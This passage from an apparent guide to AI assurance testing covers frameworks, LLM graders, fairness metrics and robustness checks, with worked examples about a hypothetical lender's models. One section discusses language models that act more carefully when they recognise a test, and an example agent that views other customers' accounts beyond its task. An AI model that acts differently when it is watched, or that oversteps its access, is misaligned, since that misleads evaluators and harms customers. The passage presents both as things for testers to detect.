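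Most of the criteria concern what the company does. One transparency check, for example, requires an in-house policy on communicating with consumers. The evidence is the policy document, so a company can complete a check like this without running the model.

The toolkit has software tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. It has none for privacy. The tests work on models that take tables or images as input. The fairness tests compare error rates between groups, and the robustness tests compare a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for language-model applications.

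AI Verify has no general pass mark. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) says that AI Verify does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". The current framework still uses outcomes, processes and evidence, and IMDA tells each organisation in its 2026 guidance to set its own threshold. Moonshot gives grades from A to E, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* tells users to judge for themselves what is acceptable.

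The UK framework also has 11 principles, but they are advice on how to test, such as testing for drift and making sure that a system fails safely. For what to test, it lists 21 quality attributes. Robustness is not one of them, although it has its own test module, and privacy is covered mainly through security and legal compliance.

*How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, describes a framework that groups tests into nine modules, from checks on input data, through fairness and adversarial testing, to monitoring after release. Teams choose and combine modules according to the type of system, its use and its risk. Under the functionality module, teams testing a rule that grants a benefit to people with incomes under £20,000 should try an income of exactly £20,000. A learned model needs statistical tests on data not used to train it.

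Boban gives sample targets, such as 90% accuracy or a gap between groups of no more than 3%, but only as illustrations. Teams record their own targets during planning. If a gap between groups remains after testing, someone has to approve it and give a reason.

AI Verify is more useful to a company that wants ready-made software and a list of evidence to collect, while the UK framework is more useful to one deciding what to test at each stage of a project. Both leave the hardest decision, where to set the pass mark, to the organisation. This is defensible because an error rate that is tolerable in a poetry generator would be dangerous in a medical tool. But a customer learns very little from "we tested with AI Verify" unless the company publishes its pass marks and results.

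### Generative and agentic systems

The lender's credit model normally gives the same application the same score every time, but its chatbot may answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. In *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single passing run is therefore weak evidence, and that consistently high scores over weeks are much stronger. They add that a cloud provider can update the underlying model without telling its customers, so the chatbot can change even when the lender's staff have not altered it.

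Repeating a test shows how consistent the answers are but does not widen the test's coverage. Thirty questions asked ten times each produce 300 answers, but these cannot be treated as 300 independent trials because they cover only 30 questions. Testers should report both the average across runs and the worst run, since some customers will get the worst answers.

They also have to test the whole application. The chatbot searches the lender's documents and then writes an answer from what it finds, and either step can fail. It can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong document, in which case it will probably get a similar question wrong. Testing each step separately catches this.

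The same problem is worse for agentic systems. Suppose an agent at the lender correctly changes a customer's repayment date but views three other customers' accounts in the process. A test that checks only the final result would pass the agent, so the testers also need to record its actions and set requirements for them. IMDA leaves agents mainly to future versions of its guidance.

Many testers use a second language model to grade the answers, because people are slow and expensive and a fixed rule can't recognise every acceptable wording. The grader's errors go straight into the test result. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are unacceptable, which puts it exactly on the 95% mark. The grader catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It therefore reports 40 + 19 = 59 bad answers, and the chatbot fails with a score of 94.1%. If the testers know the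 grader's two error rates, they can correct the result:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (5.9% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 5%

To estimate those rates, people grade a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The testers have to count missed failures and false flags separately rather than rely on overall agreement, because a grader that approved everything would agree with the people on 95% of these answers. A random sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten bad ones, too few for a reliable catch rate, so the testers should add answers that people have already judged bad. Having two people grade each answer shows how far people disagree, which limits how closely the grader can be expected to match them. The testers also need to keep the same version of the grader, or an unchanged chatbot may get a different score next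 month.

According to IMDA, graders can favour longer answers and be inconsistent from run to run. In the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a grader from the same family as the model under test may be biased, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. IMDA advises starting with a small test because a very low score is sometimes caused by a problem with the grader.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

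The Global AI Assurance Pilot is the best recent record of how practitioners do this work. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in February 2025, and its findings came out that May. It paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a hospital tool for summarising medical reports and a tool for screening job candidates. All but one of the applications were live, though seven of the live ones were in beta or limited to selected users.

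The participants cared most about accuracy, which was a priority risk for 15 of the 17 applications. Unfair bias was a priority risk for five, and inappropriate disclosure of data for three. An assurance team that tests only fairness, robustness and privacy would miss the most common concern.

Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Testers could use public question sets to check for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check whether an application answered correctly from a company's own documents. They used historical records where they could and wrote or generated the rest. Fourtitude, which deployed a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, supplied 68 questions on topics such as race and religion, and the testing firm AIDX used language models to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts.

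At Changi General Hospital, the original plan was to compare the tool's final summary and recommendation with an expert's. The testing firm Softserve added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the tool extracted from the reports with the correct facts, and the other compared its recommendation with the one those facts implied under the standard medical guideline. Ordinary scripts could run both checks, which reduced reliance on an AI grader and helped locate faults. The case also shows that average scores can mislead, because a summary that gets the number of polyps wrong may be useless however good the rest is.

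Human and AI graders each helped evaluate 13 or 14 of the 17 applications. AI Verify Foundation concluded that human grading alone will not scale, but that experts are still needed at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. It also found that organisations underestimate how much expert time this takes.

Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. Two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

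The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how people design tests, but not of how many applications failed or whether anyone corrected them. All the testers came from outside the deploying organisation. An internal team would have easier access but would still have to find good test data.

The foundation later started a programme that gives 12-month accreditation to firms that sell technical testing. It doesn't cover a company's own assurance function, which therefore has no equivalent certificate.

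### Unforeseen harms and models that recognise a test

The main objection to fixed test families is that they miss unforeseen harms. The lender's testers may check typing errors and abbreviations while the model penalises people whose postcode changed in a boundary review. A larger sample would not help, because none of the tests covers postcode changes.

The usual approach is to combine fixed tests with exploratory ones and turn each discovery into a new test. In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in language models. The experts found it in everyday use as well as in response to adversarial prompts, most often as gender bias in situations such as caregiving. The exercise also produced data for new benchmarks. In the pilot, the firm Advai tested CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, with public sets of attack prompts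 and then with 386 prompts that people had written for the service. The tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

Incidents are the other source of new tests. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's recommendations by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes a recommendation to test a system under conditions similar to those of past incidents. If a customer complains about the postcode fault, the lender can add a postcode test and run it on every later version.

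This reply is convincing for harms that somebody notices, but it works slowly, and when an incident reveals the harm, someone has already suffered it. Adding tests to a family also brings back the problem of false alarms. With 60 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises to 95%. Testers should number each edition of a family and keep a core of unchanged tests, or they can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

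A second objection is that some language models behave differently when they recognise a test. The lender's credit model cannot do this because it receives only the fields of an application, but a chatbot reads whole sentences, and tidy wording, invented company names or an implausible emergency can reveal that a question is a test. If a model is more careful when it detects such signs, its score will overstate how well it behaves with customers. Adding more questions of the same kind makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows the confidence interval around an inflated score.

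New tests from red teaming do not solve this, since a model may recognise those too. The testers can at least look for the effect by writing each request in two forms, one that looks like a test and one modelled on real customers' messages with the personal details removed, and comparing the failure rates. If the chatbot fails 2% of the obvious tests and 5% of the realistic ones, the lender should judge it by the 5%. The wording might explain part of the gap, so the testers should also check that the two forms are equally difficult. A gap of zero does not rule out the effect, because the model may have recognised both forms as tests. For systems of this kind, the lender also needs to grade a regular sample of real conversations after release and compare the failure rate with that of the tests.

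## Fairness tests

The fairness tests for the lender's credit model start with its inputs, because a faulty variable is easy to remove before anyone has calculated a result. The testers then compare the model's decisions and error rates across groups. Finally, they change only the applicant's group in an application and check whether the decision changes.

### Reviewing the input variables

A model that never receives an applicant's sex or ethnicity can still treat groups differently if another input carries the same information. Testers remove every legally protected characteristic and then check the remaining inputs for proxies. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) includes postcode, occupation, income and education among its examples.

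For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around US lending, and several described how lenders review the variables in a model. Staff first ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then measure how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. Some institutions sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a defensible link to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones may not be used. A lender might put gaps in employment on the yellow list because they help predict repayment but are more common among women who have had children.

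The review works less well on combinations of variables. Working part-time and working in a primary school are each weak evidence of an applicant's sex, and together they are stronger evidence. The testers can train a second model to predict sex from all the inputs at once. If it succeeds, the inputs contain information about sex, but the credit model may not use it.

The online lending platform Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), a party to the agreement, acknowledged during the monitoring that an analysis of variables could not rule out proxies for race formed by interactions between them. In its last report, Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the variables included close proxies, but it did find lower approval rates for Black applicants. A review that finds no proxies among a model's inputs therefore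 cannot replace comparing outcomes across groups.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of group B ÷ approval rate of group A

Suppose the new version of the credit model scores 2,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The groups could be men and women, as in the rule that the lender's managers signed, or two ethnic groups. The model approves 1,200 people in group A, which is 60%, and 450 in group B, which is 45%. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75, so an applicant from group B is three-quarters as likely to get a loan as one from group A.

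The testers also need an interval. A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit, so they calculate the interval for its logarithm and convert the ends back:

- ln(0.75) = −0.288
- standard error = √[(1 − 0.45)/450 + (1 − 0.60)/1,200] = 0.039
- −0.288 ± 1.96 × 0.039 = −0.365 to −0.210
- converted back, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.81

The customary pass mark is 0.80, but whether the model passes depends on which rule the lender uses. It fails if the lender compares only the ratio with the mark, or if the whole interval must lie above the mark. It passes if testers can fail it only by showing that the whole interval lies below the mark, because the top of the interval is 0.81. With twice as many applicants and the same approval rates, the interval would run from 0.71 to 0.79, and the model would fail under all three rules.

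A wrongful refusal is serious enough to warrant the strictest rule, which requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold. With this many applicants, the model would have to approve 515 people in group B to pass, 65 more than it did, for a ratio of about 0.86.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from hiring. Four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is a sign of possible adverse impact.

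The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding where to investigate further. Lenders borrowed it, but RiskTemplate's compliance guide *Disparate Impact Testing for AI Lending Models* (2026) warns that a ratio above 0.80 does not protect a lender and that courts and regulators also use tests of statistical significance. Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing* asks for a standard threshold for credit, complaining that each institution interprets its own ratios.

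The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion of 9 June that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind their interpretive parts in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The calculation is unchanged, but a lender that keeps 0.80 as its pass mark should write down its own reason for the number.

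### What the ratio can hide

The ratio is very different if the testers count refusals instead of approvals. Suppose a model approves 98% of group A and 94% of group B. The ratio of approvals is 0.96, which passes easily, but the model refuses group B three times as often as group A. The testers should report both rates alongside the ratio.

A gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a large bank approves 60% of 200,000 applicants in one group and 59% of 100,000 in another, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but the ratio of the approval rates is 0.98. Many lenders therefore also check whether a gap is large enough to matter, which is called practical significance. Relman Colfax found differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants at Upstart, but none exceeded its thresholds for practical significance, so it did not pursue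 them further.

The approval ratio also applies to only one cut-off. For scores, interest rates and other quantities, testers use the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average for group B − average for group A) ÷ standard deviation

If group B's average credit score is 640, group A's is 670 and the standard deviation is 80, the result is −0.375, which means the average applicant in group B scores a little over a third of a standard deviation lower than the average applicant in group A. The fair-lending software company FairPlay points out that a negative difference is bad for the group when the measure is a credit score, but a positive one is bad when the measure is an interest rate.

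Two groups with the same average score can have different approval rates. Suppose both groups average 650, but the standard deviation is 40 for group A and 80 for group B. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is 610, the model approves 84% of group A and 69% of group B, although the standardised mean difference is zero. The lender therefore needs to check both the standardised mean difference and the approval rates.

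### Comparing error rates

A gap in approvals may reflect a real difference in how likely people are to repay. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, give this as the main weakness of adverse impact ratios. The next tests therefore bring in repayment, and they use three definitions:

- Equal opportunity: P(approved | would repay) is the same in both groups. People who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.
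- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(approved | would default) is also the same in both groups. The model makes each kind of mistake equally often.
- Calibration: P(repays | score of s) = s in both groups. If the model gives 100 people an 80% chance of repaying, about 80 of them repay, whichever group they come from.

The eight error-rate measures in the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit consist of four rates and their complements. For example, if a lending model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, it wrongly refuses the other 10%.

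A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate error rates on past borrowers, but an earlier version of the model chose those borrowers, so the rates are weak evidence about the people that version turned down. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see who repays, at the cost of some bad loans. It could also find out from a credit bureau how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although those who got no loan anywhere would still be missing.

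Comparing default rates among approved borrowers is a misleading test of fairness. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If most approved applicants in group A have a risk near 2% and most in group B a risk near 8%, group B's borrowers will default more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both groups.

### Why error rates and calibration conflict

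Suppose the lender did know who would repay. The table uses the applicants from the first test and a simplified model with two scores, one above the cut-off and one below it. The higher score means a 90% chance of repaying and the lower score a 40% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 1,400 (70%) | 625 (62.5%) |
| Approved | 1,200 | 450 |
| Would repay, among those approved | 1,080 (90%) | 405 (90%) |
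| Would repay, among those refused | 320 of 800 (40%) | 220 of 550 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 77% | 65% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 20% | 12% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since each score means the same thing in both groups. But it approves 77% of the good payers in group A and only 65% of those in group B, so it fails equal opportunity by 12 percentage points.

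Now suppose the lender gives group B the same error rates as group A. It approves 77% of the 625 good payers, about 482 people, and 20% of the 375 who would default, which is 75. Of these 557 borrowers, 87% repay, against 90% in group A, so an approval no longer means the same thing in both groups. The general formula shows why:

share of approved applicants who repay = t × p ÷ [t × p + f × (1 − p)]

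Here t is the share of good payers the model approves, f is the share of defaulters it approves, and p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who would repay. If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the results differ too. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never makes one of the two relevant kinds of mistake, such as approving a defaulter. Calibration of the lower score then imposes a similar condition on refusals, so if the base rates differ, in practice only a perfect model avoids the conflict.

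Equalising the error rates would give 77 more good payers in group B a loan and raise the ratio of approval rates to 0.93. It would also produce 30 more defaults, which cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. The managers have to decide whether the change is worth making, since statistics can only describe its effects.

If the lender sets strict pass marks for every measure, no realistic model can pass. The testers should choose one measure that can stop a release, based on the harm they want to prevent, and use the rest for diagnosis. If they want to prevent people who would have repaid from being refused loans, equal opportunity is the natural choice. If they want to prevent one group from paying too much for its level of risk, calibration is better. A rule about approval rates, like the one the lender's managers signed, needs no repayment data, which is an advantage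 if past discrimination affected who was able to repay.

Coots and colleagues found a version of this conflict in about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. If the platform had priced everyone's risk accurately, the returns should have been similar. Coots and colleagues built their own risk model from the same inputs because the platform withheld its risk score. That model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

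Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected its calibration. It would also have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and cut the rate for Black applicants by 3 points, widening an approval gap. US law does not let a lender use race or sex in this way. The result comes from a reconstruction of one platform's model. Differences in default rates between groups of borrowers who paid the same interest rate also support it.

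### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the testers copy an application, change only the characteristic being tested, and compare the two decisions. This test is the closest to the everyday idea of discrimination, because nothing else about the applicant can explain a difference between the decisions.

The credit model will pass the simplest version of the test because it does not receive the applicant's sex. The test is still worth running on the whole application system, where a title such as "Mrs" or a first name might reach the model by mistake. The testers could also change a stand-in for sex, for example by adding a career break, but this may affect the applicant's ability to repay. A changed decision would therefore need an explanation and would not prove discrimination.

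Only the pairs in which the decision changes show an effect of the characteristic. Suppose the testers run 1,000 pairs and the decision differs in 30, 22 times against group B and 8 times against group A. If the characteristic made no difference, the 30 should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The testers should report the total number of changed decisions as well as how they split. If 15 went each way, neither group would lose overall, but 30 people would get a different answer because of their group.

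### Inferring groups from surnames and addresses

Most of these tests require the lender to know who belongs to which group. US rules restrict lenders from asking about race, with mortgages as the main exception. Many US lenders therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with the make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

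In a simplified case with two groups, suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the applicant's area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.005% of its White population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02% = 0.008% for Black and 0.6 × 0.005% = 0.003% for White. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73%.

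The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) calls this a useful simplification that is probably false in practice, and says BISG's categories are narrow. People with uncommon names get an estimate based only on where they live, according to *ℓBISG* (2026), which proposes a way to use lists of names instead. *STRATA* (2025) gives BISG's error rate on Florida voter records as 15.1% and notes that it often classifies minority residents of affluent areas as White. Lenders are more likely to approve these residents, so the errors distort approval rates as well as the count of people in each group.

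Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong ratio if testers use them carelessly. Suppose half the applicants live in an area where 80% of people belong to group A, and the other half live in an area where 80% belong to group B. The true approval rates are again 60% and 45%, so the model approves 57% of applicants in the first area and 48% in the second. A tester who counts each person as 80% of one group and 20% of the other gets rates of 55.2% and 49.8%, a ratio of 0.90. Assigning everyone to their more likely group gives 0.84. The true ratio is 0.75, so the model passes under both methods when it should fail.

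The testers can recover the true rates by solving two equations, 0.8a + 0.2b = 57% and 0.2a + 0.8b = 48%, which give a = 60% and b = 45%. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) show in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* that ordinary regression can recover the rates for thousands of applicants with different probabilities. This works only if, within each group, surname and area are unrelated to approval. Area is often related to it, because richer neighbourhoods have more creditworthy residents, so they suggest using surnames alone and adjusting for income. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their method reduced the typical error in the Black–White ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. All three researchers work for Stratyfy, which sells software to lenders.

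Real lending data show a similar understatement. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which weighting by BISG probabilities gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while probabilities based on photographs gave 2.3. Photographs are also an imperfect guide to race, but a lender that relies on BISG should expect to underestimate its approval gaps. If it must use inferred groups, it should set a stricter pass mark or correct the estimate. It should also check the method on mortgage applicants who have stated their race.

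### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

In the EU, organisations generally need a specific legal ground to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender could compare women and men without facing this restriction. To compare ethnic groups, it can now use Article 4a, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

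Article 4a lets the providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. All of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
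- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

An older provision already gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Union explains that the way an organisation uses a system can also cause such bias. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act's main obligations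 for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027.

The conditions on access and deletion matter most for an assurance team. The ban on other parties seeing the data favours internal testers, because a lender would have trouble sending the records to an outside testing firm. The testers need the same data to retest a corrected model, so the lender should not treat a bias as corrected, and delete the data, until the retest is complete. After deletion, the testers may have to collect the data again to test the following year's version.

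### Intersections of groups

A model can treat two groups equally on average and still treat some of their members badly. Suppose it approves loans for 30% of women and 70% of men in one ethnic group, and for 70% of women and 30% of men in another. If the four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for women, for men and for each ethnic group. The ratio of approval rates is then 1.0 both between the sexes and between the ethnic groups, although women in the first group and men in the second are less than half as likely to get a loan as the other applicants.

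The remedy is to test each combination, but the samples soon become small. The table varies the size of the subgroup being tested, while holding group A at the lender's 2,000 applicants and the observed ratio at 0.75.

| Applicants in the subgroup | Approved | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 45 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 18 | 0.53 to 1.06 |

When a subgroup has only 40 applicants, the fairness test result is consistent with both a severe gap and no gap, so whether the subgroup passes depends almost entirely on the pass rule. Combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands also creates 40 subgroups to test, enough to produce false alarms in most releases.

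The lender can combine several months of applications, as long as the model and the cut-off have not changed. It can also use a statistical model that pulls the estimates for small subgroups towards those for similar ones, which reduces noise but can hide a subgroup that really is different. It can use past complaints or a known history of discrimination to choose the few subgroups whose results can stop a release. The lender must also be careful about publishing results for very small subgroups, because a table of approvals for three people may reveal what happened to each of them.

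### Fairness tests for language models

The lender's chatbot does not approve loans, so its testers have to decide what counts as unequal treatment. The chatbot might give some customers worse answers, steer them towards more expensive loans or describe a group insultingly. Each problem needs a different test.

In paired-prompt tests, the testers send the same request under different names and compare the answers. A name can also suggest age or social class, so they use many names for each group. They run each prompt several times, as in the chatbot's other tests.

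Question sets test for stereotypes more directly. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, gives the model a scene with two people from different groups and a question about which of them behaved badly. In some versions the scene doesn't contain the answer, and a model that picks one of the two anyway may be relying on a stereotype. These sets are inexpensive to run and make models easy to compare, but few customers ask a lender's chatbot similar questions.

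Quality-of-service tests measure whether the product works equally well for everyone. Suppose speakers of a regional dialect rewrite 500 customer questions in their own words. The chatbot gives 480 acceptable answers to the originals and 455 to the rewritten versions. The ratio of acceptable answers is 0.95, far above the four-fifths threshold, but dialect speakers get more than twice as many bad answers (45 versus 20). For a chatbot that usually works, the lender should therefore base its pass mark on failure rates.

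Good results on simple tests are weak evidence of equal treatment in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job candidates and varied the candidates' apparent race and sex. In simple set-ups, telling the models not to discriminate could remove gaps in interview rates between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, gaps of up to 12% appeared. These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, so a test that looked only for bias against Black candidates or women would have missed them.

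Questions that name a group can also miss bias that depends on how someone writes. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though some of the same models made favourable associations when asked about Black people directly. The models are now old, so the result doesn't show how current ones behave, but it shows that a model can pass a test that names a group and still fail one based on dialect.

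The lender should give most weight to pairs based on its own customers' questions, and run them with the chatbot's usual instructions and documents. Public question sets are still useful for rejecting a badly biased model before anyone spends weeks building those pairs.

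## Robustness tests

Robustness tests also use the matched-pair method, but instead of the applicant's group they vary other details that should not matter, such as how someone types an employer's name. A model is robust if it performs about as well after such changes as before them.

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so testers choose from four kinds of change:

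- Natural corruption is accidental damage to an input, such as noise in a recording, blur in a photograph or typing errors in a form.
- A shift means that the people or the period differ from those in the training data. The lender might open in a new region, or interest rates might rise.
- In an adversarial change, someone picks whichever alteration does most damage, within a limit. A loan broker might try one job title after another until an application succeeds.
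- Rewording applies to language models, which may answer the same request differently when its wording or format changes.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

For natural corruption, testers usually want the average accuracy over a set of changes:

average accuracy = average, over every change c in the set, of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Here x is the input, y is the correct answer and f(c(x)) is the model's answer after the change. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses this formula with 19 corruptions of photographs at five levels of severity. This scheme comes from a 2019 benchmark.

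For adversarial changes, the average is the wrong measure, because an adversary needs only one change that works. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define accuracy within a bound ε, the largest change allowed:

worst-case accuracy = P(f(x) = y, and f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x)

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the lender's testers make 20 harmless variants of each of 1,000 applications. They don't know which decisions were correct, so they count a variant as a success if it gets the same decision as the original. For 800 applications, all 20 variants succeed. For each of the other 200, one variant gets a different decision. That makes 200 changed decisions out of 20,000, so the average score is 99% and the model just meets the lender's limit of 1%. The worst-case score is only 80%, because the decision on one application in five depends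 on the choice of wording.

Image models show the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 of them. The model with the best overall rating, EVA02-B/14, correctly classified 88% of ordinary photographs, about 71% of corrupted ones, and only about 18% under two standard attacks. Across all the models, robustness to corruption and robustness to attack had no statistically significant correlation, so testers cannot infer one from the other.

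The lender should use the average score for accidental typing errors and the worst-case score where someone could gain by finding a failure. A low worst-case score does not measure how often customers will encounter the fault, because small adversarial changes rarely occur by chance. Australia's government makes a similar distinction in *Statement 28*, which requires agencies to test AI systems on edge cases and under extreme conditions but only recommends adversarial testing.

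A heading in a test report may not show which measure the testers used. In the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, the robustness test for images applies corruptions such as blur, while the test for tabular data uses an attack algorithm to generate altered records. The toolkit's robustness results for a credit model and an image model are therefore not comparable.

### Attacks and certificates

Testers estimate worst-case accuracy by searching for changes to inputs, within the bound, that make the model err. Researchers call this search an attack, even when nobody intends harm. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust for that input. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

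*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for a weaker and a stronger attack on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same small limit on how much each pixel could change. One classifier scored 48.4% under the weaker attack and 42.4% under the stronger. Across eleven classifiers, the stronger attack lowered scores by a further 2.3 to 6 percentage points, so testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated the robustness of all eleven.

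A certificate is a proof that no change within the bound alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and that have a certificate. It is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. If a model scores 62% under attack and has a certified accuracy of 48%, its worst-case accuracy on those inputs is between 48% and 62%.

Brau and colleagues explain the cheapest way to get a certificate. It needs a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the model's scores can move for each unit of change in the input. With ordinary straight-line distance, the answer cannot change within this radius:

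certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (L × √2)

If the two scores are 0.7 apart and L is 1, the radius is about 0.5. The true L of an ordinary network is unknown, and the simple estimate is usually so high that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Engineers can avoid this by building a network with a known L. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters for classifying photographs.

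For other networks, testers can use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers and still describes verification as an open problem. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for running out of time, but lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Another problem is that many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers may be classified differently in practice.

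A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable. If the credit model wrongly refuses an applicant, a certificate shows that it would wrongly refuse very similar applicants too.

### Invariance and directional tests

The lender rarely knows the correct score for an application, but it often knows how two scores should compare. An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, as in the test with 20 variants. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other way. If an applicant's income rises and everything else stays equal, the score should not fall:

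f(income, other inputs) ≤ f(higher income, same other inputs)

This property is called monotonicity, and *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines it formally for credit scoring.

Suppose the testers raise the income in 5,000 loan applications by 10%. The score falls in 150 cases, and in nine of them an approval becomes a refusal. Those nine show the direct harm, but the other 141 also matter because the same fault could lead the model to refuse a later applicant who is closer to the cut-off. A likely cause is that the training data contained few borrowers with that combination of income and circumstances, and several of them happened to default.

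Keeping everything else equal takes some care. If the model also receives the debt-to-income ratio, the testers have to recalculate it whenever they change debt or income, or they will be testing an applicant who could not exist.

Another directional rule is that a longer delay in payment should count more heavily against the borrower. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a model that broke this rule. A borrower already more than 30 days late with a payment could get a better score by waiting another month to pay. Such a model treats people unfairly and gives them a reason to pay late.

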